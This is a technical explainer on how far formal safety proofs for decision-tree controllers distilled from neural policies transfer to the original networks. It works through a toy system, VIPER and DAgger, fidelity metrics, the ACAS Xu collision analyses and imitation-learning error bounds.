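# Safety guarantees of a verified distilled controller versus the original neural policy

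## A neural policy and the tree that copies it

A neural policy is a trained neural network that controls a system. It takes the system's current state, such as the position of a cart and the tilt of a pole standing on it, and returns an action, such as a push to the left or right. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network's weights over many trial runs to earn more reward. A policy can earn a near-perfect average reward and still let the pole fall from a few starting states, which test runs may well miss. Ruling out such states requires a proof, and proofs about neural networks take a lot of computation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that checking whether a network can output a forbidden action somewhere in a given region of inputs is NP-hard, and that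 the worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Many engineers therefore train a much simpler controller, usually a decision tree, to output the same actions as the network, and they verify the tree instead. This training step is called distillation. But the tree is a different function from the network, so a proof about the tree does not automatically hold for the network. Explaining how much of the proof carries over requires some terms from control theory.

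### State, action and closed loop

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the action u is the controller's output. The dynamics f give the next state from both:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

A policy π is a function from states to actions, u = π(x). Substituting π(x) for the action in the dynamics gives the closed loop, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)). The controller and system now run together, and each action determines the next state the controller receives.

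The running example has a single state variable x, and its next state is 1.5x + u, where u is the control. With u = 0 the state grows by half at every step, so a start at 0.1 passes 1 on the sixth step. The safe set S, the states the designer permits, is the interval [-1, 1]. The neural policy is N(x) = -1.2x, which a network with two ReLU units can compute exactly. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The closed loop is then 1.5x - 1.2x = 0.3x, so the state shrinks by 70% at every step.

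### Reachable sets and invariant sets

Safety means that xₜ ∈ S at every step t, for every starting state in some set X₀. Test runs cover one start at a time and X₀ contains infinitely many, so verification works on whole sets of states. The reachable set Rₖ contains every state that the closed loop can be in after k steps from X₀:

R₀ = X₀, Rₖ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x)) : x ∈ Rₖ }

If R₀ to Rₙ all lie inside S, the loop is safe for n steps. In the running example, with R₀ = [-1, 1], the network's loop has R₁ = [-0.3, 0.3] and R₂ = [-0.09, 0.09].

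The arithmetic is harder for larger networks. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, call the exact computation intractable for their nonlinear loops, so they compute an outer approximation, a larger set that provably contains Rₖ. If this larger set stays inside S, so does Rₖ. If it extends outside S, the question remains open, because the approximation alone may be the cause.

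A run of reachable sets covers a fixed number of steps. An invariant set covers all of time. A set I is invariant if the closed loop never leaves it, and one step is enough to check this:

f(x, π(x)) ∈ I for every x ∈ I

A loop that starts in I stays in I at every later step. If I also lies inside S and contains X₀, the loop is safe forever. The network's loop maps the safe set [-1, 1] into [-0.3, 0.3], so the whole safe set is invariant.

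Physical systems also get pushed around by things outside the model, such as wind or friction. Control theorists write these as a disturbance w added at each step, with a bound W on its size. A robust invariant set is one that the loop never leaves whatever the disturbance does within that bound:

f(x, π(x)) + w ∈ I for every x ∈ I and every w with |w| ≤ W

*A Set-Based Approach for Robust Control Co-Design* (2023) gives this condition in a slightly more general form and notes that it guarantees safety for all time. With W = 0.1, the network's loop maps [-1, 1] into [-0.4, 0.4], so the set meets the condition. With W = 0.8, the set fails because a state of 1 can go to 1.1, which is outside it. The bound W is an assumption that needs separate justification.

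### Properties of the controller and properties of the loop

"For every x in [-1, 1], the output is at most 1 in size" concerns only the controller, so it can be checked without the system's dynamics. "The system never leaves [-1, 1]" concerns the closed loop, and the same controller can satisfy it with one system and violate it with another. Marzari and colleagues call verification of these two kinds of property step-wise and multi-step, and illustrate them with a robot that steers by lidar. A step-wise property is that the robot never outputs "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any reading within the sensor's noise. The multi-step property is that no run from the permitted starting positions ends in a collision.

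In the running example, neither safety nor keeping the output below 1 in size implies the other. A controller that always outputs 0 keeps its output below 1 but lets the system leave the safe set. The network keeps the system safe, although its output exceeds 1 in size whenever |x| exceeds 5/6 and reaches 1.2 at the edge of the safe set.

One way to get from a property of the controller to a property of the closed loop is to derive the controller property from the dynamics. In the running example, the next state lies in [-1, 1] exactly when u lies between -1 - 1.5x and 1 - 1.5x. At x = 1, that permits any action from -2.5 to -0.5. If the controller's output falls in the permitted interval at every x in [-1, 1], the safe set is invariant. This check involves only the controller, but the intervals come from the model of the dynamics, so they are wrong if the model is wrong.

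### Why a tree is easier to verify

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, define a tree policy as a binary tree in which each inner node holds a test of the form xᵢ ≤ c, on one state variable and one constant, and each leaf holds an action. Their conference slides print a complete one for the cart and pole. If the pole's angle is at most -0.014, the output is -1. Otherwise, if its angular velocity is at most -0.201, the output is again -1, and in all remaining cases it is 1. (The two outputs are pushes in opposite directions.)

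Each leaf of such a tree has a leaf box, the region of states that the tree sends to that leaf, bounded by thresholds on single variables. A tree with L leaves divides the state space into L boxes that don't overlap. The action within a box is usually a constant, but it can also be a linear function of the state. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses linear functions in one of its cart-pole trees. With a constant action aⱼ, the closed loop in box Bⱼ is f(x, aⱼ), the system's dynamics under a fixed input. If the dynamics are linear, the closed loop is linear within each box for either kind of action, and standard solvers for formulas made of linear inequalities can handle it.

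The reachable set then has a formula with the tree written into it:

Rₖ₊₁ = the union, over all leaves j, of f(Rₖ ∩ Bⱼ, aⱼ)

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, compute it by storing Rₖ as a collection of boxes. Their verifier cuts each box along the leaf boxes, applies the leaf's action to each piece, and moves the piece forward through the dynamics. A box cut by axis-aligned thresholds is again a box, so cutting introduces no error. Moving a piece does, because interval arithmetic encloses the result in a slightly larger box. For the cart and pole, the median excess was at most 0.02% of the piece's width per step. This error accumulates, because an enlarged box may extend into a neighbouring leaf box and produce an extra piece with a different action. A "safe" verdict is still a proof, but the procedure can return "unsafe" for a controller that is safe.

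Trees are still hard to verify in general. The pieces can multiply at every step, and Schilling and colleagues give a worst case of the number of leaves raised to the number of steps, which is 59,049 for three leaves and ten steps. They also prove that the safety question for tree-controlled systems is PSPACE-complete over bounded time (in the worst case, believed to be harder than NP-complete problems) and undecidable over unbounded time, even with the simplest dynamics. Trees can also assign completely different actions to two nearly identical states on either side of a threshold, a problem that smooth networks mostly avoid.

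In practice, most of the possible pieces can be dropped because they are empty or lie inside others with the same action. Schilling and colleagues found that how often the reachable set straddled a threshold mattered most. The one-step test for an invariant set keeps the pieces from multiplying, since it needs at most L of them, but someone must first find a candidate set.

Distilled trees vary greatly in size. The cart-pole tree above has three leaves. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree takes 50 input features and has about 1,800 leaves at depth 15, or 4,200 at depth 20.

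### How a tree learns from a network

The obvious way to copy a neural policy into a tree is to run the network, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit the tree to those pairs. The data then contain only states that the network's own actions lead to, so once the tree chooses a different action, the system may move to states for which the tree had no training examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, dealt with this by letting the copy control the system during data collection. Their procedure, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs in rounds. In each round, the expert labels every visited state with the action it would have taken there, and a learning algorithm fits the next copy to all the pairs collected so far. In early rounds the expert can make some of the control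 decisions, so that a poor copy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert has control only in the first round, often worked best.

VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, adapts DAgger to trees, with the neural policy as the expert:

1. Run the current tree in the system and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network runs.
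2. Label each recorded state with the network's action at that state.
3. Add the labelled pairs to those of all previous rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this pool, picking states more often the more a wrong action would cost there.
5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one threshold test at a time.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new tree. After a preset number of rounds, return whichever tree did best in cross-validation.

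Step 4 is the new part. It weights each state by the value of the network's own action minus the value of the worst available one. These values come from the network's Q-function, Q(x, a), which estimates the total reward if the controller outputs a in state x and the network takes over afterwards. A replication of VIPER published under the paper's own title explains the weighting with Pong, where the next move hardly matters while the ball flies away from the paddle, but a wrong move loses the game when the ball is about to arrive. For training methods that produce no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action.

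The weighting makes the tree smaller, which helps verification. To play Atari Pong with a perfect score, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. But the weight measures lost reward, so a state in which a wrong action is dangerous gets a high weight only if the reward function penalises the danger.

Both papers also prove bounds on how much performance the copy loses on average (for VIPER, the proof covers a more general version of the algorithm, since tree fitting doesn't meet the proof's assumptions). Neither loop constrains the tree's output at states that no run visited. Fidelity, the usual measure of success, has the same limit because it is the share of sampled states on which the tree picks the same action as the network. The multi-agent paper, for example, computes it on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs.

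### Two trees for the running example

The network N(x) = -1.2x is simple enough to copy without VIPER. Two hand-made trees are enough, one with three leaves and one with five. Both trees' outputs are opposite in sign to x, so the rows for negative x mirror those for positive x.

| Tree | Leaf box | Action | Next state | Range of next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaves | -1/3 ≤ x ≤ 1/3 | 0 | 1.5x | -0.5 to 0.5 |
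| Three leaves | 1/3 < x ≤ 1 | -1 | 1.5x - 1 | -0.5 to 0.5 |
| Five leaves | -0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.2 | 0 | 1.5x | -0.3 to 0.3 |
| Five leaves | 0.2 < x ≤ 0.6 | -0.6 | 1.5x - 0.6 | -0.3 to 0.3 |
| Five leaves | 0.6 < x ≤ 1 | -1.2 | 1.5x - 1.2 | -0.3 to 0.3 |

The three-leaf tree maps [-1, 1] into [-0.5, 0.5], and the five-leaf tree maps it into [-0.3, 0.3]. Both images lie inside [-1, 1], so the safe set is invariant under either tree, and the table is a complete proof that both closed loops stay safe for all time. The proof uses the dynamics and each tree's thresholds and actions, but not the formula for N.

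Both trees do terribly on fidelity. The three-leaf tree matches the network's action exactly at only three points of [-1, 1] (0 and ±5/6), and the five-leaf tree at only five, so fidelity measured on a random sample of states would almost surely be zero. With continuous actions, it is more useful to measure how much the actions differ than whether they match exactly.

The loops also behave differently inside the safe set. Under the network, the state shrinks towards 0. Under the three-leaf tree, any nonzero state in the middle box grows by half at each step until it crosses a threshold, and then the tree moves it to the other side of 0. For example, a state that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.15, 0.225 and 0.3375, then to about -0.494, 0.259, 0.389 and -0.416. The reachable set from [-1, 1] is [-0.5, 0.5] after one step and never gets any smaller. All three closed loops keep the state in [-1, 1],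 but only the network's makes it converge to 0 from every start.

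## Stating which controller the proof is about

The proof covers one controller, the three-leaf tree, in one system. It shows that if the next state is exactly 1.5x + u, the tree keeps every start in [-1, 1] within [-1, 1] at every later step. Changing the controller, the starting states, the length of time, or the model of the system gives a new claim, which needs its own proof. If the state grew by a factor of 2.1 per step instead of 1.5, the tree would send a start at 1 to 1.1, outside the safe set. The network would still be safe, because its next state would be 2.1x - 1.2x = 0.9x.

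Published proofs have the same four parts. The table lists them for the three-leaf tree, three proofs by Bastani and colleagues, and one by Farooq and Iqbal, who checked in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* that drones flying over a grid rarely collide.

| Result | Controller | Starting states | Time | Model of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
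| x stays in [-1, 1] | Three-leaf tree | Every x in [-1, 1] | All time | Next state is exactly 1.5x + u |
| Toy Pong: the paddle never misses | VIPER tree with an extra node | Ball in the upper half of the screen | All time | No friction, perfect bounces, vertical speed between 1 and 2 |
| Cart-pole: the pole stays up | VIPER tree | All four state variables within 0.05 of zero | 10 steps | Linear approximation |
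| Cart-pole: the state settles at upright | Tree with linear functions at its leaves | All four state variables within 0.03 of zero | All time | Polynomial approximation of degree 5 |
| Drones: at most a 1% chance of a collision | One tree per drone, with random errors | Random positions on a 20 × 20 grid | 200 steps | Grid world with estimated behaviour for neighbouring drones |

Some of these claims are narrower than the phrase "provably safe" suggests. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the pole never falls, but their solver checked only the first ten steps, using a linear approximation that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright.

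The tree in the fourth row copies an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a controller computed from a model of the dynamics, rather than a neural network. Bastani and colleagues proved that this tree is stable, meaning that the state settles at the goal. They had first found that neither their cart-pole network nor the tree copied from it was stable, although both had a perfect reward.

Farooq and Iqbal's proof is about a slightly different controller from the tree they trained. In their model, a drone takes the action at its leaf with some probability and otherwise makes a random move. They set the probability for each leaf from held-out data, and it averages 0.94. Without the random moves, the computed collision probability falls from 0.3% to 0.25%, so the difference matters little here, but anyone citing the result should know that it applies to the tree with random moves.

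### The missing premise

Engineers who distil a network often want to know whether the network itself is safe. The tempting argument goes like this:

1. The tree keeps the system safe from every start in X₀. (Someone has proved this.)
2. The tree picks the same action as the network on 97.9% of sampled states. (Someone has measured this.)
3. So the network keeps the system safe from every start in X₀.

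Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The proof behind premise 1 does not use the network. Premise 2 is an average, so the network can output anything on the other 2.1% of the sample and on every state outside the sample. One bad action at one reachable state would make the conclusion false.

The missing premise is a bound on the difference between the network's action and the tree's. The bound must hold at every relevant state and be small enough that the tree's proof still works for the network. Raising the fidelity from 97.9% to 99.9% doesn't supply this bound, because fidelity is an average.

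The 97.9% comes from Farooq and Iqbal. Their abstract describes the safety properties as transferring from the trees to the networks, but they later explain that they verify an abstraction, not the neural policies. They also derive a bound from fidelity alone. Let ε be the probability that tree and network disagree at a given step, and H the number of steps. The chance that they disagree at least once is at most H × ε, and until they do, the two runs are identical. The network's collision probability is therefore at most the tree's plus H × ε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the added term is 4.2, so they note that the bound is useless, since no probability exceeds 1.

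The bound is useful only if the tree agrees with the network very closely. For the bound to guarantee that the network's collision probability stays under the 1% limit, ε would have to be at most (0.01 - 0.003) / 200, or about one disagreement in 29,000 states. The validation set has 20,000 states, so even a tree with no disagreements on it would not show that ε is this small.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes. The drones collided in 0.2% of them, against the 0.3% computed for the trees. The gap was larger for the probability that the drones capture every target in time, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. The collision figure is decent evidence that the networks rarely cause collisions from random starts on this grid, but it comes from running the networks and doesn't depend on training or verifying the trees.

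### A tree that scored perfectly and could lose

The argument also fails in the other direction, because a good network doesn't guarantee a good copy. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The screen is 30 wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 long, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle.

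No controller can win if the ball starts just above the bottom and the paddle is on the other side of the screen, so the claim has to limit the starting states. Bastani and colleagues start the ball in the upper half, which leaves at least five steps before it can reach the bottom. They try to prove that the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, the time the slowest ball needs to cross the screen's height twice. Once the ball returns, it is in a permitted starting state again, so the same argument applies again, indefinitely.

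Z3, a solver for logical formulas, took the negation of the claim and searched for a starting state and a sequence of later states that follow from the tree and the ball's motion, but in which the ball doesn't get back. If there is no such sequence, the claim is true for all of the infinitely many starting states.

The network averaged a perfect score of 250 over 50 runs. VIPER's 31-node tree also had a perfect score, but Z3 found a trajectory on which it loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball.

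Bastani and colleagues mention in a footnote that the network doesn't have this counterexample, but that they can't know whether it has others. A counterexample found for one controller is easy to test on another by starting the second controller in the same state and watching what happens. A proof can't be transferred by this kind of test because it covers infinitely many starting states.

They repaired the tree's failure in two ways. One was to add a node at the top of the tree, which gives a safer action in the region where the tree had been choosing badly. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 to 9. They reran the solver after each repair, and both times it proved in less than five seconds that the controller never loses.

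The two proofs are about different closed loops. One covers a new tree, with the added node, playing the original game, and the other covers the original tree playing an easier game with a longer paddle. A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues asked why it was better to change the paddle than the policy, and whether there might be more counterexamples. The rerun rules out more counterexamples for the two repaired loops. Changing the paddle is fine if the designer can build the system that way, but then the claim has to include the new length. Neither proof covers the neural network, whichever paddle it uses.

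### A safe tree and an unsafe network

In the running example, it is easy to build an unsafe network whose copy is provably safe. If N(x) = -1.2x is changed to output +0.5 when x is in [0.900, 0.901], the next state from x = 0.9 is 1.35 + 0.5 = 1.85, far outside the safe set. The proofs for the three-leaf and five-leaf trees still hold, and if no sampled state falls in the interval, the measured agreement between tree and network does not change.

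Random testing can easily miss the interval. The interval is 0.001 wide and the safe set is 2 wide, so a uniformly drawn start lands in the interval with probability 0.0005. The probability that 1,000 starts all miss it is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once requires about 6,000 starts.

Longer runs are no more likely to reach the interval. From any start outside it, the network moves the state to within 0.3 of zero in one step, and the state never comes near 0.9 again. A thousand runs of a thousand steps visit a million states, but only the thousand starting states could have been in the interval. With more state variables, such a region is much harder to hit. One that takes up the same share of the range as the interval in each of the four cart-pole variables fills about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the state space.

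Could a real network have such a spike? A ReLU network is a continuous function, so its output can't jump, but it can climb very steeply. Six ReLU units in one hidden layer are enough. Two of them compute -1.2x as before, and the other four change the slope at 0.8999, 0.9000, 0.9010 and 0.9011. The output then climbs to 0.5, stays there across the interval, and drops back. (Parts of the two ramps are unsafe as well, which lowers the 0.61 to about 0.57.)

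The climb has a slope of about 15,800. With one hidden layer, that takes incoming and outgoing weights of about 126 at each unit, which someone inspecting the network might notice. But weights multiply from layer to layer, so a network with seven layers of weights needs only weights of 4, since 4⁷ = 16,384.

So a small network can have the spike, but training may be unlikely to produce one by accident. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained networks to reproduce a large table of scores for each action in each state. In one band of states, the score for an action dropped abruptly by as much as 15, and the networks reproduced that band badly. They explain that a continuous function needs extra weights to represent a large jump, and that fitting the jump makes it less accurate elsewhere. They removed the drop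 from the training data and added it back with a formula. This suggests that ordinary training smooths out jumps more readily than it creates them.

That is less reassuring when the network chooses among discrete actions. It then outputs a score for each action, and the controller takes the highest-scoring one. If the two best scores are close, a small, smooth error in one of them can change the action completely. Julian and colleagues found that the top two scores were close in many states. When they trained a network to minimise the squared error of the scores, it kept the table's choice in only 72–74% of the states where the table called for a turn. A training loss that penalised changes in the ranking raised this to 90–94%. A network with discrete actions can therefore have thin regions of wrong actions even if its scores have no steep slopes.

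### Aircraft collision avoidance

In ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding, the original controller is a table and the neural networks are copies of it. Once a second, the system either reports no conflict or tells the aircraft to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. An optimisation algorithm computed the table, which has scores for these five options at 120 million grid points. At over 2 GB, the table was too large for certified aircraft computers, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks that need about a thousandth of the storage.

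Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise and found that the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final set of networks. The networks did about as well as the table, but neither rate is zero, and Julian and colleagues write that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks are safe in closed loop for every encounter in which the aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart and fly within the system's range of speeds. An encounter is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They modeled favorable conditions, in which the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled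 aircraft follows every instruction exactly and at once.

Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Round every state to a grid cell before it goes into the networks, so that the networks behave like a finite table.
2. Divide all possible collision states into pieces, about 1.27 million in the first attempt.
3. For each piece, compute the states one second earlier from which the networks' instruction leads into it.
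4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which means that a collision is reachable from a permitted start.

The method usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the original networks, without the rounding, from the same starting states, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the controlled aircraft had already moved out of the path of a much faster aircraft behind it and would not have collided without the system, but the networks instructed it to turn, which brought it back into the path.

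Bak and Tran did prove a narrower claim, that the networks with rounded inputs are safe if the controlled aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They note that this doesn't show the original networks are safe, since the rounded controller is also a copy. They could confirm the collisions in the original networks by replaying them there.

Random testing did much worse at finding these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they repeated this with the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no collisions. In the vertical-closing collisions they sampled, the controlled aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

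Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their result doesn't show whether the table has the same failures. Some may well come from the table. In one collision, the networks order a turn as soon as the other aircraft comes into range, but the controlled aircraft is too slow to get away. A table with the same range couldn't have ordered a turn earlier, though it might have chosen a sharper one. Another collision looks more like a result of compressing the table. A few seconds before it, the instruction switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the other aircraft passes from -180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the networks' input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause. Replaying the collisions with the table in control would show whether it fails in these cases too.

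*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores how to compress the table without losing the system's safety. One way is to identify in advance the states where the networks' instructions differ from the table's and might be dangerous, and to keep the table's entries for those states on board and use them there. This provides the missing premise because it covers every state, not just a sample. But only what has been shown for the table then carries over to the networks, and what Julian and colleagues show for it is a low collision rate in simulation.

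## What imitation accuracy on visited states is worth

Engineers measure fidelity on a sample of states, usually taken from runs of the network. In the running example, this sample can contain just one state. If the system starts at 0 with no disturbance, the network N(x) = -1.2x outputs 0 and the state stays at 0, so a run of any length only repeats the training pair of state 0 and action 0. CART fits this data with a single leaf that outputs 0 everywhere. This tree has no training or test error and a fidelity of 100%.

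Suppose a single disturbance then moves the state to 0.001. Under the network, the next state would be 0.0003. Under the one-leaf tree it is 0.0015, and the state keeps growing by half at every step. It reaches 0.985 after 17 steps and 1.478, outside the safe set, after 18.

The tree ended up in states that the network never visits, because the network corrects a drift and the tree doesn't. This change in the distribution of states when the copy replaces the original is called covariate shift. Compounding error is the growth of small imitation errors over time, because each error changes the later states. It occurs even without a disturbance in a one-leaf tree that outputs 0.001 instead of 0. The tree's error at the only state the network visits is 0.001, but each step multiplies the accumulated drift by 1.5 and adds another 0.001, so the state leaves the safe set at step 16.

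A wider range of starts improves the training data but hardly changes the score. Suppose the network runs for 200 steps from each of many starts spread evenly over [-1, 1], and a tree counts as correct wherever its output is within 0.001 of the network's. The network shrinks the state to 30% of its size at every step, so after six steps the state is within 0.00073 of 0 and the network's output is within 0.0009 of 0. The one-leaf tree is therefore correct on at least 194 of the 200 states in every run, a fidelity of at least 97%. With runs of 2,000 steps, its fidelity is at least 99.7%. Yet this tree eventually loses control from every start except 0. A good controller spends most of a long run in a few easy states, so a copy can score well by matching it only in those states.

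This problem is well known in robotics. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it in robots that imitate an expert, which is the role the original network plays in distillation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that low imitation error does not guarantee closed-loop success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up in use.

### Bounds on the copy's expected cost

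Several theorems bound how much damage imitation errors can do. In the usual setting, a run lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed plain imitation, where the training data come only from the expert's runs. Let ε be the copy's error rate on the states that the expert visits. Then

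J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The chance that the copy makes at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε, which gives one factor of T. After a mistake, the copy may be in states unlike any in its training data. In the worst case, it then incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, at most T in total, which gives the other factor.

Some problems do cause damage this large. Ross and colleagues mention one in which the copy's cost is (1 - εT) × J(expert) + T²ε. A copy has this cost if it fails at the very start with probability εT, incurring a cost of T, and otherwise matches the expert. They also give a formula for a milder case, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, each from the previous item. With an error rate of 1% on correct inputs and a sequence of 100 items, the formula gives about 29 mistakes rather than one, because a wrong item becomes the input for the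 next prediction.

With T = 200 and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 40 out of a possible 200. With an error rate of 2.1%, it allows 840, which is above the maximum, so the bound is uninformative.

Ross and colleagues get a better bound by measuring ε on the copy's own states:

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The proof replaces the expert with the copy one step at a time. If the copy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest, extending the copy's turn by one step lets it choose one more action, at a state it has reached. This adds nothing to the total cost if the two agree there, and at most u if they don't. Over all T steps, the added cost is at most uTε.

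The size of u depends on whether the expert can recover. In the running example, suppose each step outside the safe set has a cost of 1 but does no lasting harm. The worst wrong action in the network's range, +1.2 at x = 1, moves the state to 2.7, and the network then brings it back to 0.81. Only one step was outside, so u = 1. But if leaving the safe set is a crash and every later step has a cost of 1, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. Bastani and colleagues give the cart and pole as an example of this second case, because all later reward is lost once the pole falls.

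DAgger is a way to make ε small on the states the copy itself visits. If each round has unlimited data, then after on the order of uT rounds at least one of its copies satisfies the bound plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best available policy on all the data collected. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds rises to the order of u²T². For T = 200 and u = 1, that is 40,000 rounds, up to constants, while Bastani and colleagues trained their Atari Pong tree in 80. The theorem explains why DAgger's data are better, but its guarantee doesn't cover a tree trained in the usual way.

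VIPER's bound is J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + Tε, plus a lower-order term. It has no separate factor u because ε already weights each state by how much a wrong action there can hurt performance. In DAgger's bound, u counts every mistake as if it were as harmful as the worst one.

Bastani and colleagues built a small example in which the more accurate copy performs worse. States lie in a row from -k to k, a run starts at 0, and the horizon is T = 3(k + 1). A reward of T lies just below state -(k - 1), and the controller collects it by going left to that state and then down. At the right end, state k has a slightly smaller reward, T - α, with α between 0 and 1.

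Take k = 32 and α = 0.5, so that T = 99. A policy that always goes left visits 33 states and matches the expert in 32 of them. Its only mistake is at state -31, where it should have gone down, and it earns a reward of 0. A policy that always goes right matches the expert only at the last of its 33 states but earns a reward of 98.5 out of 99. Selecting by imitation accuracy would therefore favor the left policy, with 97% accuracy and no reward, over the right policy, with 3% accuracy and almost the full reward. VIPER's weighted loss ranks them correctly.

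These bounds all limit the copy's expected cost, averaged over starting states and random events. Crashes from one start in 10,000 add almost nothing to that average, which is why VIPER's tree for toy Pong could have a perfect score and still lose from a start near the edge of the screen. The bounds also limit how much worse the tree is than the network, which someone who has already proved the tree safe doesn't need to know. Drawing conclusions about the network requires a limit on how much worse the network is than the tree.

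### The first disagreement

The bound that Farooq and Iqbal applied to their drones runs in that direction, and it holds for any two controllers that choose among discrete actions. If the tree and the network start in the same state and meet the same disturbances, their runs are identical until they first disagree, so

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + P(they disagree at some step)

With ε as the disagreement rate averaged over the H steps, the last term is at most H × ε:

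P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H × ε

The bound on the probability of failure has one fewer factor of the horizon than Ross and Bagnell's bound, because a failure counts once, whenever it happens. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a general form in which the multiplier is the largest total cost that can follow from any state. For the probability of failure, that multiplier is 1.

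The rate ε has to come from the right states. The first disagreement happens at a state that both controllers reach, so either controller's runs will do, provided that they begin from the starting distribution in the claim and every step counts equally. Other data sets can give a rate that is much too low:

- The pool of data that DAgger and VIPER collect mixes runs of the network with runs of earlier trees. If the network's own runs make up a tenth of the pool, the disagreement rate on them can be ten times the rate on the whole pool.
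- VIPER's training set over-represents states where a wrong action is costly. The rate on that set is a different average, which can be higher or lower.
- A sample from other starting states describes other runs. If a vehicle will start near an obstacle, the rate has to come from runs that start there.

The states should also be ones on which nobody trained the tree, since the rate on training data is usually too low.

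A discrete variant of the running example illustrates the bound. Suppose the network chooses among -1, 0 and 1 and matches the three-leaf tree everywhere except in [0.900, 0.901], where it outputs 1 instead of -1. From 0.9, the network moves the state to 1.35 + 1 = 2.35, far outside the safe set. Starting states are spread evenly over [-1, 1], so the controllers disagree at the first step with probability 0.0005. After that step, the tree keeps the state within [-0.5, 0.5], where the controllers always agree.

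Over 200 steps, the average disagreement rate is 0.0005 / 200 = 0.0000025, a fidelity of 99.99975%. The tree never fails, so the bound on the network's failure probability is 200 × 0.0000025 = 0.0005. The network's actual failure probability is also 0.0005, so the bound can't be improved in this case. This probability is an average over starts. From 0.9005 the network always fails, and if all starts lay between 0.8 and 1, its failure probability would be ten times as high.

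H × ε overstates the risk when disagreements cluster. If the tree and network disagree in only one run out of 1,000, but for 50 steps in a row, H × ε counts that run 50 times. Counting the runs that contain any disagreement avoids this.

More training data reduces ε only up to a point. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise the known rates for learning from n expert runs of H steps. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's is on the order of H²/n when the training loss is the simple error rate, and H/n for a deterministic expert when training maximises the probability of the expert's actions. The H/n rate assumes that the expert is in the class of policies the algorithm chooses from. A small tree usually can't reproduce a large network exactly, so its ε levels off above zero however many runs it learns from.

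### Continuous actions

The first-disagreement bound is useless for continuous actions, because the tree and network almost never agree exactly. The three-leaf tree matches N at only three points of [-1, 1], so ε is 1 and the bound on the failure probability is H. Better training doesn't help. Simchowitz and colleagues consider using n exact samples to learn a function on [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds 1. The typical error can be as small as 1/n while the probability that the learned function is exactly right at a new point is still 0.

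The effect of a small difference in action depends on which states the error bound covers. In the running example, if a copy's output is within 0.001 of the network's at every state in the safe set, the next state is 0.3x plus an error of at most 0.001. A state that starts at 0 therefore stays within 0.001 / 0.7, or about 0.0014, of 0. If the copy is within 0.001 only at the states the network visits, the state can leave the safe set, as it did at step 16 under the one-leaf tree with output 0.001.

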